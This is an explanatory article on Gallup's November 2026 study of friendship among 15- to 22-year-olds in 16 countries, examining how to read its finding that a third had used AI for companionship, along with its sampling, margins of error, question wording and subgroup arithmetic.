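# Who relies on AI for companionship in Gallup's November 2026 report on Gen Z friendship

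## What is the report, and whom did it survey?

On 17 November 2026 Gallup, an American polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, published a study of friendship among young people. They had surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their close friends, online habits, loneliness and how they rated their lives. Some questions were about artificial intelligence, and the finding that 33 percent of respondents had used AI for companionship drew much of the press attention.

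AI was a side topic in the study. The full report is titled *Friendship in an Online-Offline World*, and the one-sentence summary on Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, starts with how young people build and maintain friendships and mentions "emerging AI companionship" late, next to digital habits. The Digital Wellness Lab had already studied related subjects. Michael Rich, its founder and director, and Cori Stott, its executive director, wrote in its *2025 Impact Report* that the lab had surveyed thousands of American teenagers that year about school phone policies and their sense of belonging.

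The factors most strongly linked to wellbeing had little to do with technology. Young people with comfortable household finances, constant safety at home and a strong relationship with their main caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite position, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026). The two groups differ in all three respects, so improving only one would not necessarily raise anyone's rating by 3.4 points, as the Russian online newspaper Век noted in *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026).

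Online habits had weaker links to well-being. Scrolling through short videos, which 72 percent did often or very often, was the only online activity linked to lower life ratings after the researchers accounted for other factors; watching longer videos was not. They also measured "digital attachment", based on time spent on a person's most-used platform, time online in bed at night and how often the person felt lost without a phone. Among people with very high attachment, 42 percent reported marked loneliness and 51 percent reported symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression. Among people with low attachment, the figures were 20 and 23 percent, according to a second article, Век's *Исследование* (2026). The symptom figures come from a screening questionnaire and are not diagnoses.

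All these results come from a cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once. It can show that lonelier people are more attached to their phones, but not whether the loneliness or the attachment came first.

### Pinterest's part in the study

Pinterest, the image-search and inspiration platform, helped pay for the study. Fingerlakes1.com reported that the study had support from the Pinterest Impact Fund, the company's charitable fund. Zazoom's *L'amicizia ai tempi dei social* (2026), which reprints part of a story from the Italian news agency AGI, reported the same. The title of Gallup's launch page also includes Pinterest's name. These sources do not show how much the fund gave or whether anyone at Pinterest had a say in the questions, the analysis or the text.

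Pinterest has a stake in the subject. In September 2026, about eleven weeks before the report came out, the company wrote in *The wellbeing edit* (2026) that "the best thing you can find online is a reason to go offline". It also advertised its platform there as a place for doing rather than scrolling. Hutchinson (2026), in *Pinterest promotes its role in teen well-being*, treated this encouragement to go offline as central to the company's promotion that year.

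Several of the study's findings fit that message. In-person friendship was more closely linked to wellbeing than online-only friendship, and the results for scrolling short videos were unfavorable. Getting tasks done online, buying and selling, and creating and posting content were all associated with slightly higher life ratings. These findings don't show that Pinterest influenced the work. They are plausible without a sponsor's influence, and the results on family finances and home safety don't promote any product. If Pinterest did have any influence, it was most likely over which online activities the survey asked about and how they were grouped. The AI figures are less of a concern because Pinterest has no obvious interest in whether the share of young people who turn to AI for company is high or low.

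### Three kinds of close friendship

The researchers sorted close friendships by where they began and where the two people now keep in touch. Zazoom gives the definitions:

- In-person friendships are those that people maintain mainly face to face.
- Offline-to-online friendships began face to face but now continue mostly over the internet, as might happen when a classmate moves away.
- Online-only friendships are with people whom the respondent has never met in person.

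Two people who got to know each other in a video game, met in person once, and still talk mostly online do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The researchers treated AI companionship separately from these categories.

Across the 16 countries, a median of 93 percent had a close in-person friend and 37 percent had a close online-only friend. Only 4 percent of respondents had close digital ties and no in-person friend, so even if all of them had an online-only friend, about nine in ten people with an online-only friend would also have an in-person one. This fits the researchers' interpretation that digital friendships complemented in-person ones and did not replace them, as summarised in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article for the technology site 404 Media.

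If 93 percent have an in-person friend, 7 percent do not. Subtracting the 4 percent with digital ties leaves about 3 percent with no close friend at all, or somewhere near 480 people in the whole sample. This is only an order of magnitude, because medians do not subtract exactly. When the researchers looked at what distinguished these young people, the lack of a trusted adult outside the family stood out. According to Gault, that link remained substantial after accounting for country, gender, age, how urban the person's area was and the quality of the relationship with parents or caregivers.

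Respondents differed more in the quality of their friendships than in whether they had a friend at all. For support and closeness, 41 percent rated their in-person friendship highly, compared with 26 percent for online-only friendships. Young people with a good in-person friendship had roughly twice the odds of being in the highest-wellbeing group as those without one. Online-only friendship showed no comparable benefit after the researchers accounted for other kinds of friendship. Among people with close online friends, 68 percent would have liked more time with friends in real life.

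### What the percentages summarise

Fingerlakes1.com and the earlier of the two Век articles describe the 93 percent as a median. With 16 countries, the median is the midpoint between the eighth and ninth highest national percentages. The later Век article calls the figure an average, which would be the mean of the countries' percentages.

For example, if 20, 25, 33, 36 and 60 percent of young people in five imaginary countries have some habit, the median is 33 percent and the mean is 34.8 percent. If the share in the last country rises to 80 percent, the mean rises to 38.8 percent, but the median stays at 33.

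Both methods can give a small country as much weight as a large one, so neither produces the share of all young people in the 16 countries taken together. To calculate that share, Gallup would need to weight each country by its number of 15- to 22-year-olds, and the United States would then count for more than ten times as much as Australia. Readers therefore can't expect to get an exact number of respondents by multiplying one of these medians by 15,925. Press accounts include the AI companionship figure but not how Gallup combined the countries. A median is most likely, given how Gallup summarised the friendship results.

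### How Gallup found the respondents

Fieldwork ran from 28 May to 21 August 2026 and surveyed 15,925 people, according to both Век and Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*. Gault gave the total as more than 16,000, a rounding error of about 75 people that makes no difference. More importantly, Gault described the surveys as online, but not all the interviews took place online.

Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 countries and probability-based samples with face-to-face interviews in the other two, Fingerlakes1.com reported. In a probability sample, researchers select people by chance from a list or map that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of being selected. A nonprobability sample is chosen without this random selection. Online, it usually comes from an opt-in panel, whose members sign up with a survey company, often for small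 rewards. The company sends out questionnaires until it has enough respondents of each age, sex and region.

Press accounts name eleven of the sixteen countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these are in Europe, one is in Asia and none is in Africa, though the other five countries may well add to the regional range. The accounts do not identify the two countries where interviews were face-to-face. Survey companies tend to choose that method where internet access is patchy, so those two may be among the five unnamed countries.

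The press accounts also leave out any details of parental consent. Respondents aged 15 to 17 are minors in most of these countries, and survey companies often reach minors through a parent who already belongs to a panel. If Gallup's suppliers did so, the sample could lean towards teenagers who get on with their parents, since a parent on bad terms with a teenager seems less likely to pass on a questionnaire. That lean would matter because the caregiver relationship is one of the study's main predictors of wellbeing.

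The other is weighting, which means counting some people's answers for more than others' so that the sample matches official statistics. If young women make up 60 percent of a country's respondents but 49 percent of its population at that age, a statistician can count each woman's answers for less and each man's for more. This works for characteristics that a census records, but much less well when a sample has too many people who spend their evenings online, because no census counts them.

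### Whom the sample can represent

The survey covers people aged 15 to 22, which is half the age range of Gen Z, usually defined as people born from 1997 to 2012, who turn 14 to 29 in 2026. It leaves out people in their middle and late twenties, many of whom have jobs, partners or homes of their own, and whose friendships may be quite different from those of a 16-year-old at school. The findings may hold for them too, but the survey contains no evidence either way.

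An online survey also cannot reach people who are offline. This is probably a minor problem in most of the eleven countries named in press accounts, because nearly everyone there between 15 and 22 has a phone. The more serious omission is likely to be people who have a phone but use it lightly and would never think of joining a survey panel. They may differ from panel members on what Gallup wanted to measure, such as scrolling, online-only friends and AI use.

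The timing of the survey could also account for part of any gap between countries. Much of the fieldwork took place during the northern hemisphere's summer holidays, when students see less of their classmates and have little homework to take to a chatbot. In Australia and Brazil it was winter, and schools were open for much of the period. A question about the past month therefore covered different parts of the school year in different countries.

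The survey covered young people in 16 countries. That is a respectable number for a survey of this kind, and much better than the single country that many studies of teenagers and technology cover. The 16 are still a selection, so "the world's young people" would be an inaccurate description of the sample.

### Sampling error, with an example

Any survey that questions some people and not others will miss the true figure by a little, simply through the luck of who ends up in it. For a simple random sample, statisticians can calculate how large that error is likely to be. If *p* is the share who give some answer and *n* is the number of people who answered, the 95 percent margin of error is

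1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters usually quote it for that case. If the 15,925 people were split evenly across the 16 countries, each country would have about 1,000. Putting 0.5 and 1,000 into the formula gives a margin of 0.031, or roughly 3 percentage points either way. If the true share in a country were 50 percent, about 95 out of 100 such samples would give a result between 47 and 53 percent.

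The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. If a fifth of a country's respondents used AI daily, for example, the margin for those 200 people would be about 7 points.

| Group within one country | People | Margin at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,000 | ± 3.1 points |
| One third of respondents | 330 | ± 5.4 points |
| One fifth of respondents | 200 | ± 6.9 points |

Comparisons between groups are even less certain, because each group's figure has its own margin of error. With 200 daily AI users and 800 other respondents, the margin on the difference is almost 8 points. A 5-point gap in a single country could easily be due to chance, though the same gap across all 16 countries would be much harder to attribute to chance.

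Weighting widens these margins because counting some people's answers more than others' has the same effect on precision as surveying fewer people. If weighting raised the variance by half, 1,000 respondents would give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 667, and the margin would rise from 3.1 to 3.8 points.

For 14 of the 16 countries, even the corrected margins are only a guide, because the formula assumes that participants were chosen at random, and people largely decide for themselves whether to join an opt-in panel. Differences between those who join and those who don't bias the results, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that bias. Suppose 28 percent of all young people in a country have used AI for some purpose, but 33 percent of those in survey panels have. A survey of 1,000 panel members will give an answer near 33 percent, and a survey of 100,000 will give one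 even nearer to 33 percent, still about five points too high for the country. Pollsters sometimes publish margins for opt-in samples on the assumption that weighting has removed the differences that matter, and those margins are only about as reliable as that assumption.

Careless answers are another problem with paid panels, and they distort small percentages the most. If 4 in every 100 respondents had answered three yes-or-no questions about the three kinds of friend by tossing a coin, on average 1.5 of them would have landed by accident in the group with close digital ties and no in-person friend, which is more than a third of the 4 percent reported. Survey companies screen for careless respondents, with mixed success, and the true number here could be much lower. The 93 percent is much less affected, because a few random answers can move it by only a point or two.

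Comparisons between groups in a panel are often more reliable than the percentages themselves. If the young men and young women on the panel are keener on AI than other people their age by about the same amount, both figures will be too high, but the gap between them will be roughly right. Comparisons are less reliable for groups defined by their online habits, such as daily AI users or people with online-only friends, because those habits may also have led them to join the panel.

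The two countries with face-to-face interviews come closer to what the formula assumes, although interviewers usually visit clusters of homes in the same area, which widens the margins again. But some people who would report on a web form that they are lonely, or that they talk to a chatbot for company, will not tell an interviewer in person. If either country has an unusually low figure on such a question, the interviewer's presence could account for part of it.

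## What did the survey count as relying on AI for companionship?

The 33 percent are people who said they had used AI for companionship, and someone can do that without relying on it. None of the press accounts quotes the question word for word. The closest paraphrase comes from Neto (2026), in *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, an article for the Portuguese technology site Pplware, which lists three uses of AI:

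- 82 percent of young people had used AI to clear up a doubt, or to look up information, as Gault put it.
- 68 percent had used it to ask for advice about a worry or a decision.
- 33 percent had used it as company or as a friend.

Neto gives all three figures as country medians, like the friendship figures.

Neto was translating an English-language report into Portuguese, so "company" in the article may have been "companion" in the original. But the word "or" probably isn't an accident of translation, and it makes the item easier to agree with. A respondent who would never call a chatbot a friend can still say yes if they have had one on in the background on a dull evening.

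### The period, the answer options and the base

Neto writes *já usaram*, "have ever used", and Gault's wording means the same. For most respondents, "ever" covers about three and a half years, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the summer of 2026. At the start of that period, they ranged in age from 11 or 12 to 18 or 19. Gallup also asked how often people had used AI in the past month. If the question about the three uses had the same time limit, the 33 percent would describe current habits much better, but neither article mentions one.

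Press accounts do not give the answer options either. Gallup may have asked respondents to tick all the uses that applied from a list, or to answer yes or no for each use. People generally report more when they answer each item separately, because they can miss items when skimming a list. The difference can be several percentage points, which matters when comparing the 33 percent with a figure from another survey.

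Neto and Gault both describe the three figures as shares of all the young people surveyed, and there are two reasons to believe them. Gallup included non-users in the total when it reported how often people used AI. Also, if the figures were shares of AI users only, nearly one in five AI users would never have looked anything up with it, which is hard to believe because that was the most common use on the list.

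It makes only a modest difference whether the companionship share is a percentage of all respondents or only of AI users. If it covers all respondents, at least 82 percent of whom have used AI, the share among AI users is between 33 and 40 percent. If it covers only AI users, and nine in ten young people have used AI, the share among all young people is about 30 percent.

Gallup interviewed people face to face in two countries, which Neto identifies as Kenya and South Africa. Neto describes the 72 percent who often scroll through short videos as a share of young people with regular internet access, so Gallup seems to have excluded people without it from at least some results. A face-to-face sample in Kenya may include many people without regular access. If Gallup excluded them from the AI questions too, the companionship figure there would be too high for the age group as a whole, though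 the median for 16 countries would hardly change.

### How far the three uses overlap

The three percentages add up to 183, so respondents could report more than one use, and they reported nearly two on average. At least half must have both looked something up and asked for advice, since those two shares add up to 150.

The overlap between respondents who had asked AI for advice and those who had used it for companionship could range from about 1 percent of all respondents to everyone in the companionship group. The high end, where companionship users are a subset of advice seekers, is much more plausible, because a person who treats a chatbot as a friend has probably told it about a worry at some point. Gallup could settle this by publishing the cross-tabulation, a table that shows how many people gave each combination of answers.

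Even without that table, the totals suggest that a large share of young people did not regard asking a chatbot about a worry or a decision as companionship. If 68 percent had asked for advice and 33 percent had used AI for companionship, then at least 35 percent or so, about half of the advice seekers, had asked for advice but did not report companionship.

### Where advice ends and companionship begins

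Suppose a 17-year-old has quarrelled with a close friend and asks ChatGPT whether she should apologise first. This is advice about a decision, so it belongs with the 68 percent. She then asks for a shorter version of the apology she has drafted, which is help with writing and may not fit any of the three uses. The friend doesn't reply, and at midnight she is still typing to ChatGPT, mostly about the holiday the two friends took last summer. Most people would say she is now using it for company, because she has stopped asking what to do.

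All of this happened in one conversation with one chatbot. If Gallup surveyed her two months later, she might report using it only for advice, because the evening began with a question, or for both advice and companionship. A rough test is whether she would have closed the app once she had her answer. But respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as companionship, and a girl who is embarrassed to have a chatbot for a friend will decide differently from one who jokes about it with her classmates.

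Researchers also disagree about what counts as companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, includes asking for advice on friendships and life choices among the things that "AI companion users" do. The girl would meet that definition by 10:05.

Wording can also lower the number of people counted. In a Brazilian survey that Leme (2026) reported in *Epidemia de solidão* for the magazine *Veja*, 54 percent had turned to AI for advice on personal decisions, but only 34 percent used it as a friend or adviser. Some people who asked AI for advice therefore did not say they used it as a friend or adviser. People seem more willing to report what they did with AI than to call it by either name. Gallup's companionship item, as Neto renders it, uses the word "friend", while the items on information and advice describe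 only actions. This difference may explain some of the drop from 68 to 33 percent.

### What translation can do

Gallup probably needed the questionnaire in at least eight languages, judging by the countries named in press accounts. "Companion" and "friend" are much harder to translate than "looking up information."

The Spanish *compañero* can mean a classmate, a colleague or a partner. The Polish *towarzysz* means companion, but Communist Party members also used it to address each other, so a translator might well avoid it. Poles tend to use *przyjaciel*, the dictionary word for "friend", only for a few people they are very close to, so a Polish teenager asked whether AI had been a *przyjaciel* would face a stricter question than an American asked whether it had been a friend. In Japanese, a translator could choose *hanashi-aite*, someone to talk to, and a single chat would then be enough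 to answer yes.

The meaning shifted in press coverage, even within one article. Antipov, writing in Russian, made three different claims. He described the 33 percent as having used AI for friendly conversation, which is a kind of chat and less than having AI as a friend. His article opens by saying that one in three young people uses AI as a conversation partner and companion, which is about the role AI plays. It later refers to participants who perceive AI as a companion, which is about what they believe.

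Survey companies usually check a translation by having a second translator put it back into the original language, or by asking a few people in each country to explain what they think the question means. These checks catch outright mistakes, but they are less good at catching a correct word that is slightly warmer or cooler in tone than the English one. Such a difference could shift a country's figure by several points even if its young people behave no differently.

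### Using, having and relying

Gault opened the article by reporting that 33 percent "had an AI companion", and later wrote that the same 33 percent "used it as a companion". Saying that they rely on AI for companionship is a stronger claim than either.

| Description | Frequency | Attachment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI as a companion | Once is enough | None needed | Any chatbot |
| Had an AI companion | Repeated contact over a period | Some, to one particular companion | Suggests a companion app or a lasting character |
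| Relies on AI for companionship | Regular, or whenever the person is lonely | Strong enough that losing it would hurt | Any chatbot |

Gallup's question, as Neto and Gault paraphrase it, supports only the first row. A 20-year-old who once joked with a general assistant for half an hour could truthfully say yes. So could a 16-year-old who talks every night to the same character on a companion app, a service designed to maintain a personality and remember what the user has told it. Each counts once in the 33 percent, and the published figures don't show how many respondents resemble either of them.

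Gallup's figure does not depend on people using a special companion product, although "having" a companion suggests one. People can find company in ordinary assistants, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) used the term "AI companion users" for people who had social, emotional or personal exchanges with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Some surveys do ask whether people have an AI companion. In one by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries said they had one, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). That figure came out two months before Gallup's and is almost the same size, so the two are easy to confuse.

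Half of the daily AI users in the Gallup survey had used AI for companionship, and the share of young people who used AI daily ranged from 20 percent in the United States and the United Kingdom to 39 percent in Brazil, according to Neto. If 30 percent of all respondents were daily users, they would account for 15 of the 33 percentage points of companionship use, and people who used AI less often would account for the other 18. If 39 percent were daily users, the split would be about 20 and 13. These estimates are rough, but it seems safe to say that at least a third of companionship users, and quite possibly more than half, did not use AI every day. Some of them may still have relied on it once a week or during a bad month.

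Records of what people type into chatbots also suggest that companionship is a small part of most people's use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 percent of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. This figure and the 33 percent can both be true because one counts messages and the other counts people. For example, if 100 users send 100 messages each, and 33 of them send 6 personal messages while the rest send none, personal messages make up 198 of the 10,000, or about 2 percent. Even those 33 users would have sent 94 percent of their messages about something else.

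The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's users include adults of all ages, small talk may not count as personal reflection, and the analysis leaves out companion apps, where nearly every message might qualify. Still, it shows that both figures, a large share of people and a tiny share of messages, can be correct.

Unlike Gallup's question, a question about reliance might ask how often a person turns to AI for company, what they would do if the service closed, or whom they go to first. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reports a survey of 1,110 Gen Z job seekers in South Korea that included a question of the last kind. Seventy percent said they had confided worries or inner thoughts to generative AI. Asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31 percent chose friends, 26 percent AI and 18 percent family. Job seekers are an unusual group, and worrying about an interview is different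 from being lonely, so these numbers don't carry over to Gallup's respondents. They still suggest how much larger the share of people who have ever confided in AI can be than the share who turn to it first.

Using a chatbot for personal questions is easily mistaken for relying on one. A survey by the centre at Elon University asked Americans whether they used chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions. 김 also reported that Lee Rainie, the centre's director, took the answers as showing how wide a range of Americans rely on AI for emotional support and personal advice. The launch page uses a more careful phrase, "emerging AI companionship". According to Век, the next phase of Gallup's project will look at young people's experiences in more detail, with results expected in early 2027. Those results could supply the missing information on frequency.

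### Rating the companionship

Gallup also asked companionship users about the quality of the experience and reported their answers as high, medium or low. Medium was the most common rating in most countries, and the share giving a high rating ranged from 12 percent in Poland to 45 percent in Australia.

The ratings help distinguish people who got something out of AI companionship from those who only tried it. If 33 percent of young people in a country had used AI for companionship and 12 percent of those users rated it highly, the high raters would make up about 4 percent of all young people there. If 45 percent of users rated it highly, they would make up about 15 percent. Either figure is probably a better guide than the 33 percent to how many people value AI as company.

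Quality ratings are still a poor measure of reliance. Someone who relies on a chatbot, talking to it every night for lack of anyone better, may find it repetitive and rate it low, while someone who has one delightful conversation and never goes back may rate it highly without relying on it at all.

The researchers warned that these ratings "should be compared cautiously with those for human friendships", as Gault quoted them, because young people may expect different things from a chatbot and a friend. Across the 16 countries, 41 percent rated their in-person friendship highly. Without that caution, a reader could compare this figure with the Australian 45 percent and conclude that young Australians find chatbots at least as good as friends.

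People rate things against what they expect of them. A chatbot that answers at two in the morning, stays polite and remembers the name of the user's dog may get a high rating because it does everything the user hoped for. A friend who takes two days to answer a message may get a medium rating, even if she is the person who would come to the hospital. Not being able to come wouldn't lower the chatbot's rating, because the user wouldn't expect it to.

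The two sets of ratings also come from different groups of people. Nearly everyone has an in-person friend, so those ratings include many lukewarm friendships, such as those between people who happen to sit together in class. Only about a third had used AI for companionship, and most of those who found the idea silly or unpleasant had never tried it, so they didn't rate it. If everyone surveyed had been made to spend a week with an AI companion, the share of high ratings for AI would probably have been lower.

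It is also unclear whether Gallup asked the same questions about human friends and AI companions. The ratings of human friendships covered support and closeness, but the press accounts don't include what the AI ratings covered. Identical questions would remove that doubt, and comparing ratings only from people who had both a friend and an AI companion would deal with the difference in who was answering. The difference in expectations would remain, but researchers could get around it by asking about events, such as whom the respondent contacted the last time something went badly wrong and whether it helped.

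## Which young people are most likely to use AI for companionship?

Among the groups with a reported figure, daily AI users are the most likely to use AI for companionship. Half of them had done so, compared with 33 percent of all respondents. The figure was 42 percent for another group, probably young people with an online-only friend, though this is unconfirmed. Press accounts contain no figures by gender, age, household finances or place of residence.

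The 50 and 42 percent figures are less certain than the 33 percent figure because Gault and Antipov, who both wrote about the AI results in some detail, give the 33 percent but neither subgroup figure. Both do report that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, which is the main reason to connect the 42 percent with that group.

### What the 50 percent implies for everyone else

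The 33 percent is an average of the rate among daily AI users, who use AI for any purpose at least once a day, and the rate among everyone else. If *d* is the share of daily users, the rate among everyone else is

(0.33 − 0.50*d*) / (1 − *d*)

For example, if 30 percent of respondents are daily users, the other 70 percent account for 18 of the 33 percentage points, which is about 26 percent of that group (18 out of 70). The table covers the range of national shares, from about 20 to almost 40 percent.

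| Share who use AI daily | Companionship use among everyone else | Among less frequent AI users only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 29 percent | 33 percent |
| 30 percent | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| 40 percent | 22 percent | 26 percent |

The last column leaves out people who have never used AI, assumed to be 10 percent of respondents, because they can't have used it for company and would lower the rate for "everyone else". Their true share is uncertain, but it can't be above 18 percent, because 82 percent of respondents had looked something up with AI. If it were 18 percent, the figure in the middle row of the last column would rise from 30 to 35 percent.

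Young people who use AI daily are about twice as likely as other young people to have used it for companionship. The difference between daily and occasional users is smaller, at 50 percent versus roughly 30 to 35 percent.

Young people who don't use AI every day are a mixed group. In the United States, 51 percent of Gen Z (ages 14 to 29) use generative AI at least weekly, according to Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*. If 20 percent use it daily, about 31 percent use it weekly but not daily. Suppose 45 percent of that 31 percent had used it for companionship. The rate among the remaining half of young people would then need to be only about 18 percent to bring the total to 33 percent. The largest drop would be between weekly users and those who use AI less often or not at all, and comparing daily users with everyone else would hide it.

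These calculations assume that the 33 percent is a share of all respondents. If it were a share of AI users only, and one in ten respondents had never used AI, the 26 percent in the middle row would fall to 21 percent. The 33 and 50 percent figures may also both be medians, so each rate in the table could be off by a few points.

The two questions also seem to cover different periods: the past month for frequency of use, and any time for companionship. A student who talked to a chatbot for companionship every night two years ago, but has hardly used one since, counts as a companionship user but not a daily AI user. Such cases raise the companionship rate among people who don't use AI daily, which makes the gap between them and daily users look smaller than it would if both questions covered the same month.

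### Why daily use and companionship use go together

The simplest explanation is that someone who opens a chatbot every day for homework has many more chances to stay and chat than someone who opens it twice a month.

Opportunity alone would produce a much larger gap than the reported one, though. Suppose that on any day when a young person uses a chatbot, there is a 0.2 percent chance that the conversation turns into company. After a year of daily use, the chance that this has happened at least once is

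1 − 0.998³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52

which is close to the reported 50 percent. For someone who uses a chatbot on 24 days of the year, the same formula gives about 5 percent, and for someone who uses it once a week, about 10 percent. The rate among less frequent users was probably 30 percent or so. Young people therefore seem to differ a great deal in how readily they treat a chatbot as company. Some do it within their first few conversations, and others use AI every day for years without doing it.

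American adults show a similar pattern. In its May 2026 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 66 percent of daily chatbot users were what it calls AI companion users, compared with 0 percent of people who used chatbots once a year or less. The shares for people who used chatbots a few times a week, a month or a year were 49, 35 and 30 percent, presumably in that order. A daily user opens a chatbot perhaps a hundred times as often as someone who does so a few times a year, but is only about twice as likely to be a companion user.

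The center's percentages are not comparable with Gallup's because the center counts a much broader range of uses as companionship-related. These include amusing oneself, role-playing situations one might face and romantic chat, as well as seeking company when lonely. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a silly poem could be counted, which may be why the share is at least 30 percent even among very occasional users.

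Wanting company can also lead people to use AI more often, and anyone who talks to a chatbot for company every night is by definition a daily AI user. If these nightly talkers were 5 percent of all respondents and daily users were 30 percent, excluding the nightly talkers would shrink the daily group to 25 percent of respondents. Companionship users in that group would make up 10 percent of all respondents, so the group's companionship rate would fall from 50 to 40 percent. The rate among everyone else would stay at 26 percent. A fairly small number of heavy companionship users could therefore account for more than a third of the gap between the two groups.

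A third possibility is that something else leads to both habits. In its survey with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, Gallup found that daily AI users in the United States generally view AI more favorably than other members of Gen Z. A teenager who likes the technology will probably use it for more schoolwork and feel less foolish chatting with it. Loneliness or free time in the evening could have the same effect.

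Daily use is still a poor sign that someone wants company. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 625 active ChatGPT users, and 84.4 percent named productivity as their most frequent use. Half of the daily AI users Gallup surveyed had never used AI for companionship, and many of the other half probably use it mainly for schoolwork or writing.

Gallup could learn something about the order of events by asking companionship users what they first used AI for. If most of them began with homework and started to chat later, opportunity would be the better explanation. If many first downloaded a chatbot because they wanted someone to talk to, the search for company would matter more. People may not remember accurately after three years, but even rough answers would help.

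### Which group the 42 percent describes

Coverage of the survey links using AI for companionship to frequent AI use, having online-only friends, and being lonely. The 42 percent could describe either young people with online-only friends or lonely young people, but the first group is more likely. The figure is the share of a group that uses AI for companionship, and Gault reports how likely young people with online-only friends were to do so. For loneliness, Gault instead reports how lonely companionship users were, which would be a percentage of companionship users.

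The 42 percent figure is less likely to describe a large demographic group, such as young men. If 42 percent of young men had used AI for companionship, the figure for young women would have to be about 24 percent for the average to be 33 percent. Journalists who wrote about the AI results would probably have reported an 18-point gap between the sexes, but they do not mention one.

This 42 percent is easy to confuse with the share of young people with very high digital attachment who reported marked loneliness, which Век also gives as 42 percent but which has nothing to do with AI. Neither figure shows that 42 percent of lonely young people use AI for company, or that 42 percent of companionship users are lonely.

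If the 42 percent figure is the rate among the 37 percent of respondents with an online-only friend, that group accounts for 15.5 points of the overall 33 percent. The remaining 63 percent of respondents account for the other 17.5 points, which makes their rate about 28 percent. The gap between the two groups is 14 points, compared with about 24 points between daily AI users and everyone else. This calculation also assumes that the 33 percent is a share of all respondents.

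Such a gap could have several causes. People with online-only friends are used to feeling close to someone they know only through a screen, so a chatbot may seem less strange to them. They probably also spend more time online, and some may turn to both online friends and chatbots because they want more company than they have nearby. Gallup's researchers did not choose between these explanations. Gault quotes them as writing that the patterns do not show whether AI companionship "supplements or substitutes for human relationships".

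Those two possibilities would look the same in a single survey. For example, a 16-year-old with a close friend from an online game may talk to a chatbot while the friend, who lives in another time zone, is asleep. Or she may have started talking to the chatbot instead of her friend, who has become slow to reply. In both cases she would report having an online-only friend and using AI for companionship.

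### Why the two groups cannot simply be added

Daily AI users contribute about 15 of the 33 points, and people with an online-only friend contribute about 15.5. Some respondents belong to both groups, so adding the figures to get 30.5 counts them twice and overstates how many companionship users the two groups include.

The number of people in both groups is unknown. If the two characteristics were unrelated, the share would be 30 percent of 37 percent, or about 11 percent of respondents. The table shows how 1,000 respondents might divide in that case. It also assumes that daily AI use raises the chance of companionship use by the same number of percentage points whether or not a person has an online-only friend.

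| Group | Respondents | Companionship users | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily AI use and an online-only friend | 111 | 65 | 59 percent |
| Daily AI use only | 189 | 85 | 45 percent |
| Online-only friend only | 259 | 90 | 35 percent |
| Neither | 441 | 90 | 20 percent |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 33 percent |

These numbers are invented to fit the reported ones, and other sets would fit too. In this example, 90 of the 330 people who use AI for companionship, more than a quarter, neither use AI daily nor have an online-only friend. Among people who use AI daily and have an online-only friend, 59 percent use AI for companionship, which is higher than either reported figure but far below their sum, 92.

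The overlap is probably larger than 111, because people who spend a lot of time online have more chances both to use AI and to make friends there. If it were 160, under the same assumption, having an online-only friend would raise the chance of companionship use by about 10 points instead of the 14 in the table. Some of the 14-point difference would come from more frequent AI use among people with online-only friends. The number of companionship users outside both groups would also rise, from 90 to about 112.

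Gallup could separate the two with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the link between companionship use and one characteristic while holding others constant. It used this kind of analysis for life ratings and for who has no close friends, and it already has the answers it would need to do the same for companionship use.

### Who has online friends

If people with online-only friends are more likely to use AI for company, it helps to know who they are. In July and August 2025, a year before the friendship study, the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 1,598 Americans aged 13 to 17 about belonging, social support and online connection, using established questionnaires.

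*Where Teens Find Belonging* (Chidekel, Ho and colleagues, 2025) looked at belonging in general and found that the teenagers with the strongest offline support also reported the strongest sense of belonging online. Of the platform types in the survey, messaging apps and social media gave teenagers the strongest sense of belonging. Boys reported notably more belonging in gaming spaces than girls did.

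*Join a Free Webinar to Help Guide Your Family's Online Choices*, an announcement for parents from the Digital Wellness Lab, reports that 67 percent of the teenagers surveyed agreed that their online friends were just as important as friends they knew in person. It also reports that 54 percent often interacted with their offline friends on social media, and 77 percent felt connected to others when messaging or on a video call.

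A teenager could agree with the statement while thinking of classmates on a group chat, who would not count towards Gallup's 37 percent, so the 67 percent is not the share of teenagers who have online-only friends. The two surveys also covered different ages and countries. The lab's results show that online connection is common among well-supported teenagers, so having an online-only friend is a poor sign of isolation.

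Gallup's figures on friendship also show that most people who use AI for companionship have a close in-person friend. Only about 7 percent of respondents had no such friend. Even if all of them were among the 33 percent who had used AI for companionship, about four in five companionship users would still have a close in-person friend. If people without one used AI for companionship at the average rate, they would make up only about 7 percent of companionship users, the same as their share of all respondents.

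This doesn't rule out a much higher rate among young people without friends. The full sample includes roughly 1,100 of them, enough for a reasonable estimate across all 16 countries combined, but only about 70 in an average country. Even if 60 percent of this group used AI for companionship, about seven in eight companionship users would still have an in-person friend.

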